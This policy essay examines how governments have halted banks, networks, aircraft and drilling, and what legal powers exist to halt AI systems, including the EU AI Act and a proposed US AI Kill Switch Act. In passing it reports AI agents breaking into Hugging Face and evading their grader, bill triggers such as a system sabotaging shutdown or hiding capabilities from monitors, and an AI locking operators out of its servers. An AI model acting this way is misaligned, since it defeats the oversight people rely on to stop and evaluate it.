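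Making companies pay for more of the damage would make them more willing to halt a system, but it may make them too willing. In November 2018 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric warned customers that it might cut their power because of high winds, then decided not to. One of its high-voltage lines, a type its shutoff plan did not cover, started a fire that killed 85 people, and the company filed for bankruptcy. In October 2019 it cut off more than 700,000 homes and businesses at once. Regulators later penalised it for failing to warn tens of thousands of customers, some of whom relied on electrical medical equipment.

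## How have governments used emergency powers to stop essential services?

A government loses no sales when it stops a service and can claim to act for everyone who depends on it, but ministers also have their own motives. They may want to look decisive after a disaster, protect an industry that employs many voters, or silence their opponents. Emergency powers let a government skip its usual procedures, so it can stop a service faster, whether its reasons are good or bad. Most of the evidence about such halts comes from banks, phone networks, aircraft and oil wells.

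### Who declares an emergency

The Roman Republic normally divided power between two consuls, each of whom could veto the other. In a crisis the Senate could ask them to appoint a dictator, who took command and faced no veto. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) points out that the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself. Because he would lose power to whomever he named, he had good reason to resist appointing one unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months and depended on the Senate for money.

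Ackerman writes that Rome had about ninety dictators over three centuries and that none overstayed. But van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship*, drawing on research by the legal historian Marc de Wilde, reports that six of the 94 recorded dictators served well over six months, and that no surviving source records a quarrel about it. The main restraint on dictators was a duty of good faith, which Romans treated as a matter of religion and honour as well as law. That restraint lasted until the first century BC, when Sulla turned the office against his personal enemies and Julius Caesar took it for life.

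If the Roman arrangement applied to the scenario, the minister who declared an emergency could not be the person who then controlled the AI system. This would remove one temptation to exaggerate the danger. But there is no centuries-old custom for halting an AI system honourably, so society would have to rely more on written limits than Rome did.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, thought written limits could not constrain emergency powers. He argued in 1922 that nobody can list all possible emergencies in advance, so somebody has to decide whether one exists and what to do. In his view, whoever makes that decision holds the real power: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt's premise fits AI well, since no statute could describe every way a model might fail.

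In 1948, the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter wrote that democracies sometimes need to concentrate power, but he thought they could do so lawfully. In his view, the people who will hold an emergency power should not decide when it begins or ends, and nobody should grant one without also providing for its end. A law can set such conditions without predicting what the emergency will be.

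John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino wrote in 2004 that stable democracies now seldom use the emergency clauses in their constitutions. Their legislatures usually pass an ordinary statute that gives the executive temporary powers. The legislature can amend or repeal the statute, and courts continue to review what officials do. However, a statute passed in a hurry may stay in force for decades.

Schmitt also overestimated how much one person can do alone. In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar argues that even extreme emergency powers never leave a state wholly subject to one person's will, because formal law is only one of several constraints on officials. *The Bound Executive* (2021) tested Schmitt's account against the 2020 pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often constrained national leaders.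 A minister who wants to halt an AI system similarly needs engineers to carry out the order and a developer to explain what the system is doing.

Governments sometimes break the formal limits on emergency powers. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them. Governments may be more tempted to skip a difficult procedure, although the correlation does not prove this.

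### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman proposed a way to stop emergencies from becoming permanent. The executive could act alone at first, but the legislature would have to approve each extension by a larger majority than the last.

| Stage of the emergency | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | None |
| Next two or three months | More than 50% of the legislature |
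| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

Suppose 65 of a legislature's 100 members support a state of emergency throughout. They can win the first vote and the 60% vote but not the 70% vote, so the emergency ends after about four to five and a half months.

Ackerman was writing about detention without trial after terrorist attacks. He thought such attacks did not threaten to destroy the state, so the greater danger was that a frightened public would let its government become too strong for too long. Repeated votes make everybody reconsider whether the emergency is necessary. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers with restraint. Legislators who backed the emergency at the start can later vote to end it without seeming indifferent to the danger.

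Because the executive needs votes, it also has a reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties control of the committees that oversee the emergency. If the emergency involved an AI system, those committees would need access to the developer's records as well as the government's.

The proposal also fits an AI halt less well because letting a halt lapse restarts a possibly faulty system, whereas letting an emergency detention power lapse restores people's ordinary rights. After about seven months, 21 members out of 100 could force a restart, and those 21 might represent port towns that were losing business. Members would also be voting on whether the emergency should continue, not on whether anyone has repaired the model. Rising majorities therefore make more sense when an authority has halted a system on suspicion and still cannot name the fault.

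### The bank holiday of March 1933

On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to save a Detroit bank from failing. The closure made the danger worse by frightening depositors in other states, who could see that their own banks might be next. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, shows that cash held by the American public rose from about $5.5 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March, with almost all of the increase coming after the Michigan closure.

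President Herbert Hoover's advisers recommended closing every bank in the country. According to Financial History (2023), Hoover, who had lost the November election, would not act without the public support of his successor, Franklin D. Roosevelt, who said he had no authority yet. By Hoover's last full day in office, banks in most states had closed or were restricting withdrawals.

Roosevelt took office on Saturday, 4 March 1933, and closed all the banks at one o'clock on Monday morning. His order was based on drafts that officials had written for Hoover, according to Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holiday of 1933*. Roosevelt invoked the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law, although the country was at peace. Lawyers in Hoover's administration had doubted that the law allowed this.

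Three days later, on 9 March, Congress removed the doubt by passing the Emergency Banking Act, which retroactively certified Roosevelt's authority to declare the bank holiday. Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* reports that legislators passed the bill the day they received it, and that many had no chance to read it before voting. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that they had considered the legal question. Rejecting the bill might also have caused chaos, since the banks were already shut.

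The law professor Oren Gross argues that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes have to break the law openly and let the public decide afterwards whether to excuse them. Ackerman replies that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may later stir up the panic that excuses it. Roosevelt departed less from the law than Gross would allow, because he claimed a legal power from the start and submitted the claim to Congress within days.

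During the holiday the whole American payments system stopped, which Silber says had never happened before. Shops gave credit, and some towns printed their own notes. Roosevelt extended the closure beyond the planned four days, then explained on the radio on Sunday, 12 March, how it would end. Only banks with a Treasury licence could reopen. Those in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank would open on Monday, those in other large centres on Tuesday, and those in smaller places on Wednesday or later.

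Depositors queued to put their money back, and by the end of March they had returned two thirds of the cash withdrawn since early February. When the licensing programme ended on 12 April, 4,215 banks, with deposits of nearly $4 billion, were still shut.

Officials could not have properly inspected thousands of banks in a week. Silber quotes the economist Barrie Wigmore's view that they had no standards for judging which banks should reopen. Silber attributes the success to the government's backing of every bank it licensed. The new law let the Federal Reserve print emergency currency against a bank's assets, so a reopened bank could pay every depositor who asked for cash. The directors of the New York Reserve Bank worried about the losses this might bring and wanted no bank licensed without their approval. Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. Even with near-dictatorial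 powers, he had to persuade other people to cooperate before he could reopen the banks.

Francis Awalt, a senior Treasury official, wrote *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933*. Silber quotes him as saying that nobody knew how the public would react when the banks reopened. The public's reaction mattered so much because fear was a large part of the problem. A sound bank can fail if all its depositors want their cash at once, and it recovers once they believe it is safe. An AI system that overloads transmission lines will keep doing so however much people trust it. A government that restarted such a system could usefully promise to pay for any damage, but the promise would not fix the model.

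### Cutting off the internet

Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government had internet providers disconnect almost the whole country. Mobile phone service also stopped for about a day. The government had a legal basis for the shutdown, because a 2003 telecommunications law let the security authorities take control of networks and Egypt had been under a state of emergency almost continuously since 1981.

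Internet service returned on 2 February. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, put the shutdown's direct cost at at least $90 million. The protests continued, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February. In May an Egyptian court fined him and two former officials about the same amount for cutting communications, but a higher court overturned the fine in 2018.

Egypt's government stopped the country's internet because of what people were using it to say and organise. The network had no fault that engineers could repair to bring it back. The government decided both when the halt began and when it ended, according to what suited it.

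India's Supreme Court tried to set limits on communications shutdowns in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020). In August 2019 the authorities had cut off phones and the internet in Jammu and Kashmir as the government prepared to end the region's special constitutional status. Bhasin, a newspaper editor there, argued that her staff could not work. The court ruled that India's constitution protects speech and trade carried on through the internet. It required authorities to publish every order that suspends service, keep the suspension proportionate to the danger and never make it indefinite. A committee must review each suspension every seven working days.

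But the judges told the authorities to review their own orders instead of restoring access themselves, and the committee that checks suspensions consists of senior government officials. Slow service limited to approved websites returned that month. Fast mobile internet did not return to the whole region until February 2021, a year and a half after the authorities cut it off. India still had 65 internet shutdowns in 2025.

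*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the latest annual count by the digital rights group Access Now and its partners, recorded 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. In 2016, the groups found shutdowns in only 28 countries, according to The Wire. At least 75 of the 2025 shutdowns continued into 2026. In January 2026, UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, warned that governments were again imposing blanket shutdowns in several countries (UN Geneva, 2026).

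Besides government orders, the count includes blocked messaging apps, cyberattacks and air strikes on telephone equipment, and Rosson and Anthonio acknowledge that it may miss some cases. It is still good evidence of when officials use this power. Conflict accounted for 125 of the shutdowns and protests for 64. Another 11 were meant to stop students from cheating in exams, and it is hard to defend disconnecting a whole population for that reason. Outside India, where the law requires publication, authorities publicly acknowledged only about a third of the protest-related shutdowns.

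During protests in 2025, Togo's government slowed the internet rather than shutting it off. From 1 July to 5 September, it did this every day from 9 a.m. to midnight, which made the internet nearly useless while people were awake. This case suggests that officials could throttle an AI system to conceal something close to a full shutdown, even though throttling is usually milder than switching a system off.

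The main difference between an AI halt and an internet shutdown is that an AI halt would normally target a faulty system rather than the people who use it. That difference could disappear if people came to rely on one AI system for news, legal advice or help with organising a protest. A government could then halt the system in the week of an election and claim a safety fault. Outsiders can detect an internet shutdown, but they could not easily check whether the fault was real.

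### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Another MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months before, killing 189. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and Europe did so on 12 March. That day the US regulator, the FAA, still said it had no basis for a grounding. It issued an emergency order grounding the MAX on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in the same way.

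The FAA acted before investigators had established what caused the second crash. It used a statutory power to issue immediate safety orders, and its order set no end date. If it had waited for a full explanation, American airlines would have continued to fly more than 70 aircraft that might share a fatal fault.

The fault turned out to involve a program that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it seemed too high. The program relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the program pushed the nose down repeatedly, even as the pilots tried to climb. Boeing's redesigned program compares two sensors, acts only once for each high-nose reading and cannot overpower the pilots.

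The United States let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again on 18 November 2020, twenty months after grounding it. The FAA's published requirements for each aircraft included new software, changes to the wiring in the tail, a sensor test and a flight without passengers. Airlines also had to train their pilots in a simulator. In December 2019 the FAA's head had told Boeing that the return date it hoped for was unrealistic. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, which gave the company a strong reason to be optimistic about when it would end.

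The FAA also needed to rebuild trust, because it had let Boeing's own employees do much of the original safety approval of the 737 MAX. Other regulators no longer relied on its approval alone. The European regulator made its own assessment, let pilots silence a distracting false warning, and approved the aircraft two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

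In January 2024 a panel blew out of a newer Boeing 737 MAX in mid-flight because bolts were missing, a fault unrelated to the software. The long review had shown that Boeing had repaired a known fault, but not that the aircraft had no others.

Airlines could cope with the grounding of the MAX because they had thousands of other aircraft, while the country in the scenario has only one system. Faults are also much easier to find in an aircraft than in a large AI model. Flight recorders survived both MAX crashes, and engineers could read the flight software line by line. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so its developer may be able to change its behaviour without being able to show exactly what was wrong.

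### The drilling moratorium that failed in court

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers. Oil poured from the well for 87 days. On 28 May, with the well still leaking, the US Interior Department suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped 33 rigs. It acted under a law that lets it suspend offshore work threatening serious harm to people or the environment.

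Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and Judge Martin Feldman blocked the order on 22 June. The department had shown that one rig had failed disastrously but had not explained why the danger extended to every rig in deep water. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. The department's supporting report had also given the impression that a group of engineers had endorsed the moratorium, but several of them said they had not.

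Interior Secretary Ken Salazar replaced the order on 12 July. The new order defined the suspended work by the type of rig and equipment instead of water depth, and it came with a much longer explanation. It stopped most of the same rigs. Salazar lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early, for companies that met new safety rules. Each company's chief executive had to certify that it complied, and the company had to show that it could contain a blowout.

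The department issued no permit for a new well of the suspended kind until 28 February 2011, largely because the industry first had to build equipment that could cap a leaking well on the seabed. Drilling companies complained that the moratorium had in effect continued after its formal end. Federal economists estimated that the moratorium had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. BP, which had operated the ruined well, set aside $100 million for rig workers who lost their income.

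The Boeing 737 MAX case offers a good answer to Feldman's question about aircraft. After two similar crashes, regulators grounded that design and let other aircraft fly. An authority that finds a fault in one AI model should likewise check which other models share its training data, design or safeguards. To halt every model in the country because one has failed, it needs evidence that the others are likely to fail in the same way.

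The moratorium was more like a ban on training new AI models than a halt to a running one. Wells already producing oil kept producing, so no driver ran out of petrol because of it. A government that stopped the grid operator's AI system would interrupt the electricity supply, and a judge would have to rule on the halt within hours rather than weeks.

### Acceptable halts and abuses

Whether the service itself was dangerous distinguished the good halts from the bad ones better than legal authority or strong evidence did. Banks were failing and aircraft were crashing, but the Egyptian and Kashmiri networks were working normally. Clear legal authority did not distinguish them, since Roosevelt relied on a doubtful reading of a wartime law while Egypt's government had a statute that covered its case. Nor did strong evidence, since the FAA acted before anybody knew why the aircraft were crashing.

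The people harmed by a halt also had very different chances to challenge it. The oil-service companies won in court less than four weeks after the moratorium began, while Bhasin waited five months for a ruling that did not restore her connection. People who lose the internet may also be unable to tell anyone what is happening to them. Rosson and Anthonio found that 70 of the 2025 shutdowns coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses. An authority that halts an AI system should therefore ensure that its critics can still communicate, and should preserve the system's records where its own officials cannot alter them.

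People probably judge Roosevelt's 1933 bank holiday too favourably because it worked. If depositors had withdrawn their money again when banks began reopening on 13 March, historians might remember him for shutting every bank under the wrong law. It would be fairer to judge him on what he did before he knew the result. He still does well by that standard, because he explained the closure to the public within a week and let Congress vote on it.

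### Deciding to restart

An authority can halt a system because it has good reason to suspect a fault, but restarting it requires good reason to believe the fault is gone, which usually takes different evidence and more time. Lawmakers have given little attention to the decision to restart. Perez found that current AI stopping rules make almost no provision for a staged, evidence-based return like the one that followed the June 2026 order. A commentary from Temple University describes a similar gap in constitutions, which tend to be written on the assumption that normal government will return after an emergency but don't set out how.

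| Halt | Time until restart | Who decided | What they required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank holiday | 7 days for the first banks | US Treasury | A quick check of each bank's condition |
| Egypt's internet | 5 days | The government that cut it off | Nothing |
| Kashmir's fast mobile internet | 18 months | The authorities that cut it off | No stated repair |
| 737 MAX | 20 months in the US | FAA, and regulators elsewhere | Listed repairs, tests and training |
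| Deepwater drilling | 9 months until the first new permit | US Interior Department | New safety rules and equipment to contain a leak |

A developer knows its model best and should design the repair, but it loses money every day the model stays off, which biases it toward restarting too soon. The authority that ordered the halt is biased toward waiting, because its officials would take the blame if a restarted system caused a blackout, while banks, ports and their customers would be the ones harmed by another week's delay. The decision should therefore belong to somebody who neither sells the system nor ordered the halt, and who has enough technical skill to test the developer's evidence.

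That person would want to know what went wrong, what the developer changed, and whether the change works. Engineers can roughly answer the last question by testing. If a system handles *n* test commands without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the grid system makes a dangerous mistake less than once in a million commands, they would need about three million test commands in a row without one. If the system normally sends 10,000 commands a day, that would take 300 days, so most of the testing would have to be done in simulation.

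The rule works only if the tests resemble real operation and the system behaves the same way in both, which a capable model may not do. Perez describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had also tried to evade the automated program that graded them. If a model might do this, good test results would be weak evidence that it had been repaired, and whoever approves the restart would also need evidence about how the model reached its answers.

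Returning a system to service in stages can provide evidence that laboratory tests cannot. Roosevelt's Treasury reopened banks city by city, though mainly because its officials needed the time. A grid operator could first let the AI system make recommendations while engineers gave all the orders, then let it control one region with spare capacity, and extend its control only after some weeks without trouble. Each stage should have a condition for returning to the previous stage as well as one for advancing, because customers will press hard for the next step.

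Halts with no planned end are dangerous partly because officials get used to the power. Bunk, a website about American history, reports that in the 1970s a US Senate committee found four obsolete emergency proclamations still in force. Roosevelt had issued the oldest in March 1933, and it remained in force four decades after the banks had reopened. France's constitution lets the president decide how long emergency powers last. Charles de Gaulle used them against an attempted coup in 1961 and, as Ackerman notes, kept them for months after the coup failed.

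A long halt can also make a restart less useful and harder to carry out. After a year without the AI system, ports and banks will have hired clerks or bought from a rival, and the engineers who understood the system may have left the developer. A halt that nobody reviews can become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should.

Setting a fixed end date does not solve the problem of open-ended shutdowns, because the system might restart before it is repaired. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date, but Boeing came to know what it had to fix, so the plane's return did not depend only on the regulators' discretion. Internet users in Kashmir also had no end date, but there was nothing they could fix to get service restored.

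In the scenario, an independent reviewer might assess the halt every two weeks and publish the result. At first, the government should have to show why its suspicion is still reasonable. If it cannot name a fault after two or three months, Ackerman's rule of rising majorities would require it to persuade more and more of its opponents to continue the halt, or else let the system return in stages. Once the government has named a fault and published what would count as a repair, the developer should have to show that the fault is repaired, and the system should not return just because time has passed.

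## What legal power do governments have to halt an AI system?

Roosevelt closed the banks under a wartime statute, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX under a law on aircraft safety. As of December 2026, few laws mention halting an AI system. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies, of which seven have binding requirements about stopping: the EU's AI Act, two Korean statutes, two sets of Chinese rules, and one statute each from Vietnam and California. Only the EU Act, the older Korean statute and the Vietnamese one provide for stopping a system while it is running. California's statute only requires a developer to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labels that mark content as AI-made.

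The survey left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, so it understates what governments can do. For example, an energy regulator might be able to use ordinary electricity law to make the grid operator disconnect its AI system. Britain, Canada and India had no binding AI statute in July 2026 and would have to rely on such laws.

### A stop button postponed

Article 14 of the *EU AI Act* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then stop in a safe state, doing no further harm and leaving nothing dangerous half-finished. Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a grid operator, to suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the national authority if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk.

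Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 EU lawmakers adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which postponed both, partly because the technical standards were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, a group that includes AI in critical infrastructure (National Law Review), and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices.

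Systems already in use on those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private grid operator that installs its system in 2027 could therefore run it for years with no legal requirement for a stop button. The exemption may end sooner, because a new version of the underlying model might count as a significant change.

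The July amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, on which the critical infrastructure category depends. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The grid system would probably count, because blackouts can kill people, but a system that only schedules freight probably would not.

Even after 2027, no official will be able to shut down an AI system directly. A national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. But the authority may give the company up to fifteen working days to comply, which is too long for a failure as fast as the Iberian blackout, which took about ninety seconds.

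### The European Commission's power over models

The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose (foundation) models. Under Article 93, it may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the EU power that matters most in the scenario, because the payments operator, the ports and the grid operator all use the same model.

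The European Commission says it prefers informal technical talks with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding and then close the matter, as it does in competition cases. Both methods are better suited to disputes over paperwork than to emergencies such as an overloaded transmission line.

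In urgent cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only prima facie evidence, which looks sound on first examination, but it must still find that the developer has infringed the Act. A developer might follow every rule and still produce a model that behaves dangerously. The Commission could argue that the Act obliges developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, so leaving a danger unaddressed is itself an infringement. That argument would often succeed, but the developer could contest it in court while the halt continued.

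The same regulation helps with the problem that developers hold most of the evidence. The Commission may demand as much access to a model as the developer's employees have, and may require the developer to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do.

Another of the July amendments lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, withdraw or recall a complete AI system when the same company built both the system and its model. The amendment leaves critical infrastructure and certain systems of financial institutions to national authorities. In the scenario, the Commission could restrict the model for everyone while a national authority dealt with the grid operator's own software. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which companies and authorities must inform one another, but not the order in which they should act. No rule would require anyone to prepare the ports before the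 Commission withdrew the model.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

| Law | Who may order or carry out a halt | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force since January 2026) | The science minister | An investigation that finds a breach of safety duties |
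| Vietnam, Law on AI (in force since March 2026) | Developers and suppliers, or a state agency | A serious incident |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Regulators | A serious violation, or a refusal to correct one |
| China, rules on human-like AI services (2026) | The supplier, or regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a violation |

Korea's older statute comes closest to a general emergency power. Whoever receives a request to activate an "emergency shutdown" must comply unless there is good cause not to. So many officials hold this power that two agencies could give the payments operator conflicting instructions. It also covers only physical danger, so it would not apply to a system that was emptying bank accounts. The science minister can only recommend that developers build a shutdown function. The 2026 statute funds research into how such a function might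 work, which suggests that the power has so far been mostly theoretical.

Vietnam divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and suppliers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

China's government has strong powers over AI services, but it designed them mainly to control information. Under the 2023 rules, a company that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators may suspend the service if the company refuses. These rules would be of little use against a system that balances a power grid and does not communicate with people. The 2026 rules require a company that stops a service over a major security threat to keep the relevant records, a provision that other countries could copy.

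### Old American statutes and new machines

The United States has no federal statute on halting AI. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, addresses the risks of advanced models but disclaims any power to require licences for them. A voluntary accord between the White House and six companies in September does not mention halting. When the government wanted to stop two of Anthropic's models in June, it used export controls, which regulate who may receive a technology, not whether it is safe to run.

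Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the government to close any "facility or station for wire communication" once the president proclaims a war or a threat of war. For radio stations, a public disaster or another national emergency is enough. A lawyer could argue that a data centre which answers requests over a cable is such a facility, although its main business is computing. A faulty grid program would also be hard to call a threat of war. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency uses an old statute for a new purpose of great economic importance.

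The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. This power might work against the foreign developer in the scenario, but not against an American company whose model had simply gone wrong. The act also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on the second exemption to block restrictions on TikTok, and an AI developer would probably argue that it covers a model's answers too.

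Electricity law fits better in one respect. Since 2015, the energy secretary has been able to give grid operators emergency orders once the president declares a grid security emergency. Each order expires after fifteen days unless the government renews it, and operators have a way to recover their costs. But the statute covers cyberattacks, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms, so it probably doesn't cover an accidental fault.

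American states have focused on incident reporting. California requires developers of the most capable models to tell an authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Perez notes that neither state's law specifies what the authority should do with the report or ensures that it has the power to intervene.

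### What has stopped harmful systems

Government agencies rarely halted AI systems in the 1,213 harmful incidents that Perez studied. Perez found no stop in about 80% of them. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies ordered a halt 58 times (about one in twenty of all the incidents), courts did so 41 times, platforms or cloud providers cut the system off 34 times, and an automatic technical stop worked 32 times. Some agencies used ordinary licensing powers, as California's motor vehicle department did when it suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021.

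The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. One model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI separately classified 1,400 incidents using the same fixed questions, and Perez then excluded those in which AI was incidental to the harm. In the remaining cases, the two models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

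The 80% figure does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail. A catalogue of accidents seldom includes halts that prevented one, and withdrawing a system after the harm was over did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop.

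In 632 of the incidents, a stop was possible but the necessary technology or authority was missing. Perez classed the gap as legal or institutional in 506 of these and technical in 126. That split depends heavily on counting deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. But the gap was technical in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that act on their own, and in 51 of the 64 involving physical harm. Both groups are small, but the grid system in the scenario belongs to both. A statute that only authorised a minister to halt it might leave the minister without the technical means to do so.

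### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would require both the technical means and the legal power to halt an AI system. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

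Under a strict reading, the revenue test would exempt every new model, because a model released in June earned nothing the year before. The bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would run the scheme, to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, and the Secretary could correct the problem then. The bill would also do little about private copies like the Pentagon's, because a customer that runs a model only for itself does not offer it to anyone else.

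The Secretary could order a halt after any of these incidents, provided that it happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down.
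- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure.

Under this bill, the incident must already have occurred before the Secretary can order a halt. In the scenario, the engineers see lines running close to their limits and cannot work out why. The Secretary would have to conclude that the system was pursuing a goal of its own, which nobody knows, or wait for deaths or heavy losses. Even a 90% chance of disaster would not be enough by itself, although the earlier calculations justified a halt at 3%.

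In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu presents the bill as a response to the June export order and the break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill's text doesn't fit either event well. The June order responded to a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, which is not one of the incidents the bill lists. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so lawyers could dispute whether the bill's exception for testing still applied once the agents had reached the open internet.

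Every covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as throttling, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Switching to a backup would help the payments operator a great deal if it had one, but the bill does not require deployers to keep backups.

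Before ordering a halt, the Secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company must then preserve the model and its operating records, warn users as far as it practicably can, and confirm that it has complied. Government inspectors check its compliance, and Congress receives a report.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must keep the system off in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. In the earlier hypothetical payments halt, those seven days would cost the country $34 billion. The company could save time by petitioning within the hour. It may also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within the first 60 days.

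Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The maximum daily fine adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a model that earned more than that would still bring in more than the fine. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would defy a judge.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill gives no right of appeal to the banks and ports that would lose the service. They could try suing under general administrative law, as the suppliers of oil rigs did in 2010, but a judge might conclude that Congress meant to let only the developer challenge an order. The bill also sets no end date for an order and does not specify what a company must show before it can restart the system. A halt could therefore continue until the Secretary chose to lift it or a court intervened.

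The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but does not expressly make it a test for issuing an order. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which is separate from the harm the halt itself would cause. A Secretary could respond proportionately to a grave incident and still stop a country's wages from being paid, without having estimated the effect. The rules might close this gap, or a court might read "proportionate" more broadly, but a deployer could not count on either.

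Earlier legislation deals with some of these points better. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when shutting a model down. The fifteen-day limit in American grid law would also work here, provided that a full shutdown was followed by a milder halt when it expired, instead of an immediate return to normal service.

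According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three other proposals before Congress, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended.

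Refusing to approve a model before release does much less harm than halting it later, because ports have not yet dismissed the clerks it would replace. But approval cannot catch a fault that appears only after years of use, as in the scenario. Government evaluators working inside the developer could help with such a fault, since they would already know the system when an engineer reported something odd. Liability would also give the developer a reason to halt the system sooner, though perhaps too readily. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

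### Could an attacker use the switch?

A switch that can stop payments, freight and power together is an attractive target. A hostile government that stole the passwords could stop all three with one command instead of three separate attacks, and a criminal gang could demand a ransom for not using the switch. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, opens with a different danger, an AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

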